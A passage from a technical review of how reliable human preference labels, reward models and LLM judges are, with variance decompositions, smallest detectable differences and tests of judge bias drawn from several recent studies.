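The difference affects how we should judge a reward model. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* treats the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on their labels. Its own model is 65.7% accurate, and the paper attributes most of the shortfall from 100% to ambiguous pairs. That is right if the pairs are a mixture of clear cases and coin flips. If they are all equally hard, a perfect model would match a single expert's choice 83% of the time, and about half of the shortfall would be due to the model's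 own errors.

Real pairs probably fall somewhere between being all equally hard and being a mixture of clear pairs and two-way coin flips, but the best available test puts them nearer the mixture. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged each of 612 pairs of images, with ties allowed. All five agreed on 42.4% of pairs, and at least four agreed on 65.6%. Given 42.4% unanimity, we would expect at least four to agree on about 82% of pairs if all were equally hard, with or without ties, and on 62% under the mixture. The experts were judging how images look, so the proportions may not carry over to text.

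When the same study inferred each expert's preference from separate ratings of the two images instead of a choice between them, only 28.7% of the pairs were unanimous. The text dataset MultiPref has 10,461 pairs, each rated by two crowdworkers and two experts. *Whose Gold?* reports agreement both between the two crowdworkers and between the two experts on just 27.6% of pairs. The raters used a five-point scale, which lowers agreement, so this figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table above.

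### The same person on a second occasion

Even with many raters, an even split has two possible explanations. Every rater may be guessing, or half may firmly prefer A and half firmly prefer B. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) provides the notation to separate them. Each rater *h* has a personal probability *p<sub>h</sub>* of choosing B, and the population's preference *p* is the average of these. The variance of one label from a random rater then splits into two parts:

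$$p(1-p) = \text{average of } p_h(1-p_h) + \text{variance of } p_h$$

The variance in raters' choices on a pair of responses is the sum of chance variation within each rater and lasting differences between raters. For a pair that splits raters evenly, the total is 0.25. All of it is chance if everyone guesses, and all of it is lasting difference if each rater always makes the same choice. Researchers have to ask the same people again to measure the chance variation. People should agree with themselves at least as often as with one another, and the gap between those two rates is twice the variance due to lasting differences.

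*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is one of the few studies that had the same people judge pairs of chatbot replies twice. Participants compared two replies to their own past ChatGPT queries, one that drew on personal information about them and one that didn't. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same reply 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called one reply much better and 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

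If all the pairs were equally hard, 68% would mean that a person picks their own usual choice about 80% of the time. The sample is small, so the 95% interval for the overall rate is wide, at about 57% to 79%. For slight preferences it is about 41% to 77%, which includes the 50% expected from coin flipping. Some of the misses may be ties rather than reversals, because the scale had an "about the same" option. But the researchers had selected pairs with substantial differences, and people were judging answers to their own questions, so preferences between two near-equal responses to a stranger's question are unlikely to be steadier. The study can't measure lasting differences between people, because no two participants judged the same pair.

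Raters can also be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale. When they saw a pair again after a long delay and in reverse order, every rating was within one point of the first. Yet agreement between annotators, on a kappa-like index, was only 0.37 for overall similarity and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. Within one point is a lenient standard, and the ratings measured similarity rather than quality, but lasting differences between annotators look larger here than the random variation in each annotator's ratings.

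Single ratings on a fine scale can vary much more. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, searched PRISM for cases where one person had scored nearly the same exchange twice on a 100-point scale. In 136 of 683 such cases, the scores differed by at least 15 points. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, and another gave a correct explanation of geocaching 89 and then 15. The researchers selected 44 exact repeats with large differences and judged that 25 were *non-attitudes*, answers from people who had no real opinion to report. Because of how they were selected, the 44 cases show how much ratings can vary but not how often they vary that much.

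Wu tested whether raters notice when their choice is changed. After people picked the better of two responses, the next page sometimes showed them the other one, labelled as their selection, and asked them to justify it. They didn't object in 91% of 200 swaps, and some called the response they had rejected "specific and accurate". A fluent justification is therefore weak evidence for a label. However, other raters gave reasons that fitted their original choice without mentioning the swap, so an unnoticed swap doesn't prove that the rater had no real preference to begin with.

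### A generalizability study of essay scores

Agreement and retest rates each measure one source of error. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) estimated several at once. Thirty American college students each completed four writing tasks from the Advanced Placement Chinese exam, two stories and two email replies. Two trained examiners and seven AI models, including ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored all 120 texts from 0 to 6. The models received the official scoring guidelines and sample answers.

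| Variance component | Human, story | Human, email | AI, story | AI, email |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student | 0.286 | 0.504 | 0.345 | 0.345 |
| Prompt | 0.090 | 0.103 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Rater | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.036 | 0.000 |
| Student by prompt | 0.093 | 0.297 | 0.130 | 0.433 |
| Student by rater | 0.059 | 0.054 | 0.094 | 0.021 |
| Prompt by rater | 0.000 | 0.004 | 0.070 | 0.188 |
| Residual | 0.068 | 0.088 | 0.311 | 0.396 |

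The AI models were about equally lenient on average, as their small rater components show. But they disagreed more than the examiners did about which texts were better, so their residuals are over four times as large.

Song and colleagues then projected the reliability of other designs. With two raters and two prompts of each type, the generalizability coefficient is 0.81 for humans and 0.71 for AI. A single human rater would need four prompts of each type to reach 0.80, and adding a third human rater improves reliability little. One human and two AI raters were more reliable than three AI raters. But for emails, one human and one AI rater did better than one human and two AI raters, because the second AI rater reduced the human's weight in the average from a half to a third.

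These coefficients concern a student's general writing ability, so they count differences in how well a student does from prompt to prompt (the student-by-prompt component) as error. A developer comparing two responses to the same prompt wants to know which is better on that prompt, so for the developer this component is part of the signal. Counting it as signal raises the reliability of one human rating from 0.57 to 0.75 for stories and from 0.54 to 0.85 for emails. The reliability of one AI rating rises from 0.39 to 0.54 for stories and from 0.29 to 0.65 for emails.

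When one rater scores both texts, the remaining error is the student-by-rater component plus the residual. For the human examiners, this gives a smallest detectable difference of 0.99 points for stories and 1.04 for emails. For a randomly chosen AI model, it is about 1.8 points for both. A trained examiner can barely detect a difference of one step on a seven-step scale. If true scores are normally distributed, about a quarter of story pairs and 41% of email pairs differ by more than that. All these estimates are rough because there were only 30 students and the human figures depend on a single pair of examiners.

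Preference labelling is probably harder than the examiners' task. The examiners had years of shared standards, a published rubric, and texts from learners of widely varying ability. Preference raters often have only a general instruction to choose the more helpful response, and both responses may come from the same model and be equally fluent. Preference labels do have the advantage of being unaffected by rater severity.

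### Inconsistency with a direction

Averaging over more raters removes only random error, and Ghafouri and colleagues report evidence that some rater error isn't random. They used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), for which 100 people rated how harmful each of 150 requests to an AI would be, from 0 to 100. They grouped the requests into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected from random sets of that rater's scores. They call raters with a high ratio inconsistent.

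The half of the raters with the lower ratios gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half, and the ratio and the average score had a correlation of −0.65 across all raters. If the inconsistent raters had only made larger random errors, their average would have been about the same as everyone else's. Hiring more raters in the same proportions would not shrink this difference.

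Filtering out inconsistent raters appears to flip the majority harm label for about 11% of requests, not the 18.6% given as the paper's headline finding. The paper's simulation drew five raters at a time and called a request harmful if most of them scored it above 50. Drawing only from the consistent half of raters changed 17 of 150 labels (11.3%) compared with drawing from all raters. Drawing only from the inconsistent half changed 11 (7.3%). The headline figure appears to be the sum of these two results.

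The inconsistent raters also may not have been the ones in error. The ratio compares scores for different requests, not repeated scores for the same one. Li and colleagues wrote requests at graded levels of harm, with many borderline cases. A rater who condemns everything to do with self-harm gets a lower ratio than one who separates worried questions from dangerous ones. The correlation may therefore reflect strict judging by topic rather than greater care. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

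Differences in rater severity affect reward gaps less than harm labels. They flip labels near the cutoff of 50, but they cancel out of the gap when the same raters score both responses.

Sensitivity to wording threatens reward gaps more, because it changes one item's score and not the other's. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of requests in the same data that asked for the same thing in different words. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's boron controls and 0 to a near-equivalent request. Three pairs are few, and a single researcher judged them equivalent, but this type of error would recur whenever the same wording came up.

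### When disagreement counts as noise

Researchers differ over what disagreement among raters means, and their interpretation determines how much of it counts as noise. The traditional view is that each pair has one true label, which raters see imperfectly. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, estimate each rater's reliability, infer the true label, and give more weight in training to pairs with high consensus. This works well against careless raters, but a rater with unusual, consistent tastes may look just as unreliable.

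Another possibility is that the question has more than one reasonable answer. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use *rating indeterminacy* for cases where a rater could defend several ratings of the same item. One rater may find a long answer helpful for its detail, another may find it unhelpful for its length, and a third may see both sides but still have to choose one rating. An even split between "helpful" and "unhelpful" could therefore mean that half the raters hold each view, or that all of them think both ratings are reasonable.

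An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices can't distinguish these situations, even if raters never make mistakes. The scale needs an option for every view a rater might hold, including "maybe". In simulations, a complete scale with one rating per item was as useful for choosing an LLM judge as an incomplete scale with three ratings per item. The final version, which covers 11 rating tasks and nine LLMs, finds that validation with forced choices can select a judge that performs up to 31% worse than the one selected by asking raters for every answer they find reasonable.

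Having raters repeat their ratings won't reveal whether they interpret the criterion differently. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Each could still give the same rating every time. Fixing this requires a clearer instruction rather than more raters.

Finally, raters may understand the question the same way but want different things. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, attribute disagreement to "hidden context", such as who the rater is, and train reward models to predict a distribution of scores instead of a single score. Li and colleagues, who also treat disagreement as information, found that raters' traits, including education, politics and experience of online abuse, helped to predict harm scores but explained only 2.3% of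 the variance, or 6.9% with their interactions. Much of the total variance came from differences between requests, so the traits explain a larger share of the disagreement between raters. Even so, a developer who knew only a rater's background would miss most of what makes raters differ.

In the earlier invented example, one rater's scores had a true variance of 0.50 and an error variance of 0.80, made up of 0.50 for lasting preferences and 0.30 for chance. Suppose now that the lasting part consists of 0.20 for different readings of the instruction, 0.10 for differences between groups and 0.20 for individual taste. The noise then depends on whose preference the developer wants to measure:

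| Target of the measurement | Signal | Noise | Reliability of one rating | Smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all acceptable raters | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.38 | 2.48 |
| Average within one group | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.46 | 2.32 |
| Average under one agreed reading | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.54 | 2.15 |
| One person's own preference | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 1.52 |

Chance counts as noise in every row, but more of the other components count as signal as the target narrows. Narrowing the target lowers the threshold, but the result then applies to fewer people. A reward model fitted to one group measures that group more precisely and may be wrong for another.

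A small average reward gap can also hide strong disagreement between groups of raters. If 75% of one half of the raters prefer the response that scored 3.2, and 70% of the other half prefer the one that scored 3.1, the first response wins 52.5% of all votes. That win rate matches the reward gap of 0.1, but the gap is 1.1 in the first half and 0.85 in the opposite direction in the second. Collecting thousands more votes would confirm the 0.1 gap but would reveal the split only if the developer also recorded who cast them.

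## Re-scoring and retraining studies of automated rewards

Few developers ask raters to judge the same pair twice, but re-scoring a response with an LLM judge costs very little, and refitting a reward model takes only computing time. Researchers have done both, and how much the scores changed depended on what they varied between the two measurements.

### Ten reward models from the same data

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, fitted ten reward models to the same set of about 50,000 preference pairs with the same settings. All ten scored responses from RewardBench, a public test set for reward models. The variance of the ten scores for a single response ranged from about 3 to 14, which is a standard deviation of 1.7 to 3.7 points on a scale of 1 to 20. One model could easily give 10 to a response that another gave 7.

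Much of this could be harmless, because a model that scores every response three points higher than another still agrees with it on every reward gap. The researchers therefore also measured how much the gap between the preferred and rejected responses to each prompt varied across the ten models. This variance would be zero if the models differed only by a constant. It was not zero, but the 2025 paper shows it only in a chart. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2024) gives averages for both variances, and the last three columns below follow from its figures.

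| Test set | Variance of a score | Variance of a gap | Share of score variance common to both responses | Smallest detectable gap, from the mean variance | The same, from the median variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 | 72% | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.95 | 0.80 | 92% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 | 86% | 2.4 | 1.8 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 | 99% | 0.6 | 0.2 |

If the errors in the two scores were independent, the variance of the gap would be twice that of a single score, or 8.44 for Chat. It is actually 2.37, so if the rejected responses' scores vary as much as the preferred ones', only about 1.19 of a single score's variance of 4.22 is specific to each response. The other 3.03 comes from a shift that both responses share, which cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Treating the whole variance as error would give a smallest detectable difference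 of 5.7 points for Chat, almost twice the correct figure. A gap of 0.1 is far below the correct threshold for Chat, and below even the lowest threshold in the table.

So much cancels because of how the researchers built the ten models. They trained one reward model, froze it, and attached nine more output layers, so that all ten layers used the same network. They then trained only these layers, for half a pass through the data. Each layer multiplies the network's internal description of a response, a list of 2,048 numbers, by its own list of weights. The reward gap between two responses therefore depends only on how their descriptions differ, because whatever they share cancels. Many of the Reasoning pairs consist of a correct program and the same program with a bug, so their descriptions are probably almost identical. Their reward gaps may also be tiny, in which case a threshold of 0.2 could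 still be too high to resolve them.

Ten complete retrainings could vary more or less than this. They would produce ten different networks, which should add variation. But some of the measured variation may be left over from the random starting weights, because the learning rate was so low that half a pass could move a weight by only about 0.01, and starting weights are commonly about that size or larger. All ten layers also learned from the same labels, so the figures don't include the error that comes from hiring one set of raters rather than another.

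The median variances are well below the means because the models disagree strongly about a minority of pairs. On Chat-Hard, a threshold of 1.8 is too strict for most pairs and too lenient for those with the most disagreement. Banerjee and colleagues' training method accounts for such differences by relying less on a score when the reward models in an ensemble disagree about it.

Even a single trained reward model may score the same response differently from run to run. Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, an article by the developers of RewardBench's software, describes a user who ran one reward model three times on the same data and got accuracies of 42.9%, 47.6% and 48.0%. The runs differed only in batch size, the number of responses processed together. Software faults caused some of this variation. With one type of model, five copies of the same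 text in a single batch got scores from −2.74 to −1.98.

Even after repairs, a strong reward model chose correctly on 753 of 985 pairs when it scored them one at a time and on 764 when it scored them in batches of 20, although the average gap changed only from 2.644 to 2.631. Batch size can affect how a computer rounds its sums, which is enough to reverse the order of two almost equal scores. Interconnects puts the unavoidable error in such accuracy figures at 1% to 3%. This noise is negligible compared with the noise from retraining, but a gap of a hundredth of a point may come from rounding alone.

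### Repeated calls to one judge

An LLM judge usually varies more from call to call, and a developer can measure this variation before training starts. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, describe how Thomson Reuters, a legal and news information company, trained a language model partly on the scores of LLM judges. The judge scored each response once, and the training algorithm, like GRPO, compared the scores within a group of responses to the same prompt. Some of the spread within a group comes from stable differences in how the judge rates the responses, and the rest comes from chance variation between calls.

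Their screening test separates the two. The developer takes a fixed sample of prompts with several responses to each and has the judge score every response several times under identical settings. Scores for the same response differ only by chance, and their variance, averaged over all responses, is the re-scoring variance.

The developer also needs the spread that training would see, which comes from single calls. To find it, the developer picks one of the stored scores at random for each response, calculates the variance within the group, and averages over all possible picks and all prompts. The chance in a call is independent of the response's average score, so the two variances add up:

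$$\text{observed variance} = \text{signal variance} + \text{re-scoring variance}$$

Subtracting the re-scoring variance leaves the signal, and dividing the signal by the re-scoring variance gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

$$\text{signal-to-noise ratio} = \frac{\text{observed variance}}{\text{re-scoring variance}} - 1$$

Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1, the observed variance within a group is 0.020 and the re-scoring variance is 0.012. The signal variance is then 0.008, the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.67 and the reliability is 0.008 divided by 0.020, or 0.40. (Chen and colleagues use "SNR" for the square root of this ratio, which would be 0.82 here. An SNR of 2 in their report is a ratio of 4 and a reliability of 0.80.)

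The standard error of measurement in this example is 0.11, and the smallest detectable difference is 0.30. If two responses' scores differ by 0.1, Kelley's formula gives an expected difference of 0.04 between the judge's long-run average scores for them. The higher-scored response has about a 66% chance of also having the higher long-run average. Averaging six calls per response instead of one would raise the reliability to 0.80.

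Thomson Reuters ran the test whenever it changed the judge model, the grading instruction, the amount of reasoning before a verdict or the number of criteria in one call. It rejected set-ups in which chance accounted for most of the apparent differences between responses, but did not try to maximize the ratio. The results helped the company decide where a small judge model was good enough and how many claims a judge could check in one call.

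There is little evidence for the test. Chen and colleagues call their signal-to-noise ratio an imperfect diagnostic but say it predicted whether a reward would improve during training. They give no correlation or cutoff with this remark. A rising reward shows only that the model learned to produce what the judge scores highly. A judge that always favors long responses has a high signal-to-noise ratio, and training against it would raise the reward. For this reason the company separately checked its judges against legal and other experts, and used the test only to save the experts' time. The test also can't assess an ordinary reward model, whose scores hardly vary between calls.

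At an earlier stage of training, the company had several models write the same passage, scored the results for factual accuracy, and paired the highest-scoring version with the lowest. It dropped every pair with a gap below 0.10 because the judge's variability made such pairs ambiguous. A gap of 0.10 reaches the smallest detectable difference only if the SEM is 0.036 or less, and the median gap among the remaining pairs, 0.14, reaches it only if the SEM is 0.05 or less. Picking the highest and lowest of several noisy scores also tends to exaggerate the gap, so the cutoff should be somewhat higher than for a pair picked in advance.

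A judge can also fail by giving almost the same score to every response. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compared judges of different sizes as sources of reward. An 8-billion-parameter judge was highly accurate on a fixed test set, but its scores were nearly constant within each of the eight groups of four responses the researchers inspected. A 1.7-billion-parameter judge's scores varied more within groups, and an outside evaluator rated the model trained with it higher. Eight groups is a small sample, and some of the smaller judge's extra variation could be error. Still, accuracy on a fixed test set, where some responses are much better than others, is evidently a poor predictor of how well a judge separates four similar ones.

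### Nine judges and 42 systems

Anand used 350,000 judgments to measure how much a score depends on the choice of judge, which repeated calls to a single judge can't show. Nine judges scored the answers of 42 systems (14 language models with three prompt configurations each) three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The prompts came from three benchmarks, MT-Bench, Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2, and from a fourth set of prompts that Anand chose because systems' answers to them differed widely.

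When one judge scores each answer once, the smallest detectable difference between two systems ranges from 0.41 to 1.24 points across the four sets, assuming each set's usual number of prompts. Anand also collected 60 improvements from published papers and converted them to the same scale. Their median was 0.28.

The obvious remedy is to use more prompts, but this helps only up to a point. The error variance of a system's average score is

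$$\frac{\sigma^2_{sp}}{n_p} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{spj}}{n_p n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{e}}{n_p n_j n_r}$$

where *s* stands for system, *p* for prompt and *j* for judge, each *n* is the number of prompts, judges or repeated runs (*r*), and σ²ₑ is the re-scoring variance. The second term, for a judge's lasting preference for some systems over others, does not contain the number of prompts. If a judge likes one system's style, it will like that style on the thousandth prompt as much as on the first.

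With one judge on MT-Bench, the smallest detectable difference is 0.63 with 30 prompts and 0.54 with 80. Anand's variance components imply that adding a second judge at 30 prompts would lower it to about 0.48, almost as low as one judge would reach with unlimited prompts (about 0.47). In Anand's calculations, the best use of a fixed number of judge calls was always to spread them over more prompts and judges, never to run the same judge twice on the same answer.

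Reliability has a corresponding ceiling, which a single judge could reach only with unlimited prompts. The ceiling depends heavily on which judges count as acceptable. Three of the nine judges were included for research purposes: a deliberately weak model, an outdated one, and a copy of another judge run through a different provider. Anand regards the other six, all current models from two companies, as the panel a developer would actually choose.

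| Prompts | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six judges | Judges needed for 0.80, from the nine | Judges needed for 0.80, from the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selection | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 prompts and three runs. The better figures for six judges describe a different set of judges, so they don't contradict the nine-judge figures. Adding an independent judge requires a different model, since the copy that ran through another provider disagreed with its original only 1.4% to 5% as much as two distinct models disagreed with each other. In a separate test with five open models, judges from different model families disagreed about twice as much as judges from the same family.

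The instruction given to the judges also matters. Anand first used one general instruction throughout, then repeated the MT-Bench part with that benchmark's own instruction, ten-point scale and reference answers. On the systems, prompts and judges common to both versions, the ceiling rose from 0.623 to 0.798, and the number of judges needed for a reliability of 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. A developer could therefore gain more from a better instruction than from several extra judges.

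Very small differences still cannot be detected reliably. Neighboring systems in the top ten were on average only 0.010 to 0.013 points apart. One judge would put two neighbors in the wrong order 45% to 49% of the time, and three judges would hardly do better.

### Choosing between two answers

Judges agree much more when they choose between two answers. Even those who use a scale differently can agree on which answer is better. In a smaller experiment, Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed opponent, GPT-4o mini, on 24 prompts. Each judge saw each pair twice in each order. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The systems ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to much newer models, which makes them easier to tell apart, but without the oldest ones the ceiling was still at least 0.954.

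The answer shown first had an advantage of 8.6 percentage points on average, but for one system the advantage was 25 points. Because the effect varies so much between systems, subtracting a constant won't remove it, and the judge has to see each pair of answers in both orders.

Win rates also vary considerably by chance. Even when the responses are judged in both orders, the smallest detectable difference for one judge is 19.1 percentage points with 30 prompts and about 10 points with 500 to 805 prompts, the sizes of Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2. Anand found 53 win-rate improvements in papers. Their median was 7.0 points, and 70% were below the detection threshold for one judge.

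### What published comparisons report

All 17 published MT-Bench improvements in Anand's collection were below that benchmark's threshold of 0.54. They could still be real, because a real improvement of 0.17, their median, would usually look just like chance. The thresholds also come from Anand's general instruction, which is somewhat less precise than the MT-Bench instruction. The comparison with the other published improvements is rougher, because most of them come from tests that Anand never measured.

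Readers usually can't check these comparisons for themselves because papers leave out the necessary details. Anand searched for papers from 2024 to 2026 with five queries fixed in advance, found 628, and randomly sampled 320. Of the sampled papers, 227 compared systems with an automated judge. About 91% of those 227 named the judge and 70% gave the number of prompts, but only 46% reported any measure of uncertainty. Just 39% specified the judge's version, 20% said whether they had run the evaluation more than once, and 16% controlled the order of presentation.

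A language model extracted these facts from the papers. A person who checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's answers agreed with it 88% of the time overall, and almost always on whether a paper had repeated its evaluation. They agreed much less often on the judge's version, so the rate reported for it is uncertain. The paper also gives two different bases for these rates, 227 papers in the text and 92 in the table caption.

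### From systems to responses

Anand compares systems by their average over many prompts, while training compares responses to a single prompt. As in Song and colleagues' essay study, differences in how well a system does from prompt to prompt are error for ranking systems but signal for choosing between responses. For MT-Bench, the components look like this:

| Source | Variance | Comparing systems | Comparing responses to one prompt |
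|---|---|---|---|
| System | 0.044 | signal | signal |
| System by prompt | 0.286 | error | signal |
| System by judge | 0.029 | error | error |
| System by prompt by judge | 0.267 | error | error |
| Repeated calls | about 0.10 | error | error |

Anand gives the first, second and fourth figures, and the other two follow from the published reliabilities. For two responses to one prompt, the error variance of a single call is about 0.40 and the reliability is about 0.45. The smallest detectable difference is then about 1.7 points on the five-point range. For two systems compared over 30 prompts, it is 0.63, because averaging over prompts reduces the error.

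If a developer had run only one judge and repeated its calls, as in the Thomson test, the error variance would have been 0.10, the smallest detectable difference 0.9 points and the reliability 0.86. On these figures, repeated calls would reveal only about a quarter of the error. The rest comes from the judge consistently scoring particular answers higher or lower than other judges do.

These estimates are for answers from 42 systems. Responses that one model writes during training probably differ less, so the reliability would be lower than 0.45. The smallest detectable difference should change less than the reliability, though it would be smaller with the six current judges than with all nine.

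Stored answers can make the error look even smaller. The service was returning copies of earlier answers, and if Anand had not noticed, the last row of the table would have been zero. The same fault would make the signal-to-noise ratio in the Thomson test infinite. Anand also found that some judges returned nothing when their output limit left too little room for reasoning, so a judge can drop out of a panel without an error message.

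### Strict judges and new versions

*LLM Judges as Raters* studied essays. Different writers answer the same prompt, so their essays are closer to a group of responses in training. Twelve LLM judges scored 2,377 essays at least three times each. Of these, 977 were practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, marked from 0 to 1,000, and the rest were by American students.

On the Brazilian essays, the average scores of the strictest and the most lenient judge were 219 points apart. Differences in severity made up 16.7% of the total variance, second only to differences between essays. Yet every judge's scores had a similar correlation with the human marks, between 0.47 and 0.56. Correlation doesn't depend on the average level of the scores, so it can't show that one judge is much stricter than another.

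A judge's severity cancels out of a reward gap if the same judge scores both responses, but a hosted judge can change even when the developer keeps using the same product. The study compared an older and a newer version of a model in five cases, and severity shifted in all of them, by up to 133 points. If a developer tracked the average reward through such an upgrade, the language model would seem to suddenly improve or deteriorate when only the judge had changed. Re-scoring the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts. The provider also withdrew one of the judges midway through the study.

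Two calls per essay were enough for a dependability of at least 0.80, which measures how well a judge reproduces its own scores. But the averaged scores were still less accurate than a second trained human's on the Brazilian essays and on three of the four American sets. Anand found a similar pattern with expert-rated news summaries. Going from one judge and ten articles to nine judges and 50 articles raised reliability from 0.71 to 0.96, but the rank correlation with the experts rose only from 0.60 to 0.71 and stopped improving well before the numbers of judges and articles reached their maximum.

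### A design that measures the judge

Some reliability coefficients are appealing because they need neither repeated calls nor a second judge. One is the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, which measures internal consistency, or how much the items of a test agree about which candidates are good. Zhu tested it on answers whose correct verdicts were known.

Zhu constructed 210 short answers to 15 science questions and gave each question a checklist of ten points. Each answer contained a random selection of these points, and misleading sentences on the same subject often replaced the missing ones. The judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, marked which points each answer contained and returned usable verdicts for 180 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the points, almost always because it marked a missing point as present. The coefficient was 0.522 for the judge's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones.

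Anyone who took 0.52 for the reliability of the judge would therefore have to give the same mark to a judge that never errs. The value comes mainly from the checklist. For ten items with an average correlation of ρ, the standardized form of the coefficient is

$$\frac{10\rho}{1 + 9\rho}$$

The correlation between points was only 0.098 because Zhu had put them into the answers largely at random. This gives 0.52 before any judge is involved.

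The judge's errors had two opposing effects on the coefficient, which happened to cancel out. Random errors would have lowered it to about 0.47. But these errors clustered in certain questions and answers, so an answer that got one undeserved point tended to get others. This made the items look more consistent and brought the coefficient back up to 0.52. With only 13 questions left in the analysis, the difference between the two coefficients could be as large as 0.07 in either direction, but Zhu's argument that a judge's mistakes can raise the coefficient as well as lower it doesn't depend on an exact match.

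To measure a judge's reliability, a study needs either correct verdicts or a deliberate change in the scoring method. Correct verdicts show where a judge errs and in which direction. In Zhu's data, five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of the 85 errors. Such errors don't cancel in a reward gap, because a response that lacks one of those five points gains from the error and a response that contains it does not. Without correct verdicts, a study can vary the wording of the judge's instruction, even at temperature zero, and estimate how much of the variance comes from the wording.

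For training, the responses should come from the current version of the language model, with several responses to each prompt. Several judges would score every response under several wordings, at least twice each. With 20 prompts, eight responses per prompt, three judges, three wordings and two calls for each combination, this takes 2,880 calls. The error in the difference between two responses' scores then consists of the interactions of response with judge and with wording, plus chance. For a reward model, the same design means fitting several complete models with different seeds and samples of raters. In either case, experts would still need to judge some of the pairs to catch errors shared by every judge or model.

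## Tests on responses of equal quality

Expert judgments are slow and expensive. A cheaper way to catch errors that every judge or model shares is to score responses that are equally good. The true gap between these responses is zero, so any gap in their scores is error, including the systematic error that re-scoring does not reveal.

The method finds only errors caused by something that differs between the two responses. Two copies of the same text differ only in the position where a judge sees them. A text and its paraphrase also differ in style, and two different correct answers differ in content as well. The method can find more kinds of error when the responses are less alike, but they are then less certain to be equally good.

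### Identical responses

In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) measured how often a judge prefers one of two identical answers when it could have called a tie. They call this rate dark current, after the small current a light sensor produces in total darkness. They ran 120 such comparisons on each of three open models. Llama-3.1-8B picked a winner in 80 of them, while Qwen2.5-14B and Qwen2.5-32B never did.

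Llama's rate of 67% may not reflect how it judges real responses. In 80 of the 120 comparisons, both answers were empty or consisted of spaces, so a judge could reach 67% without ever preferring one of two identical answers that contained text. In an expanded version of the study, Usami and colleagues separated out the blank answers and added real responses. They took 102 prompts from *RewardBench 2* (2025), the successor to RewardBench, and showed the judges two copies of a correct response to each. A Qwen2.5 and a Qwen3.6 model both stayed within the permitted error rate, though even a judge that makes no error in 102 comparisons could have a true error rate of up to 2.9%. In a later run on the same prompts, another model, gpt-oss, did not stay within the permitted rate when given a neutral instruction.

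A judge could pass this test by calling everything a tie, so Usami and colleagues also paired each correct response with an incorrect one. Under a strict instruction to ignore small differences, both Qwen models still passed the test on duplicates but recognized too few of the real differences. In an extension to 485 prompts, the judge passed both tests overall. But on prompts with precise instructions to follow, it agreed with the benchmark only 38% of the time under the strict instruction.

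For an ordinary reward model, duplicates would expose only technical faults, such as the batching fault that Interconnects described.

### The same content in different words

Usami and colleagues also wrote 60 pairs of answers that covered the same required points in different words. The two answers in a pair differed in length by at most five words. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, so the results can distinguish a preference for a wording from a preference for a position.

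| Judge | Same wording won both times | Same position won both times | One win, one tie | Tie both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 45% | 53% | 2% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0% | 8% | 35% | 57% |

Qwen2.5-14B called every pair of duplicate responses a tie, but it never called a reworded pair a tie in both orders. About half of its preferences followed position, and these cancel out if a developer always runs both orders. The other half followed the wording, and repeated calls would not remove them.

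With the strict instruction, Qwen2.5-32B never picked a winner among these pairs. However, when one answer lacked a required point, the judge picked the better answer in only 50% of pairs, down from 94%, and called the rest ties. It still recognized every difference of five points.

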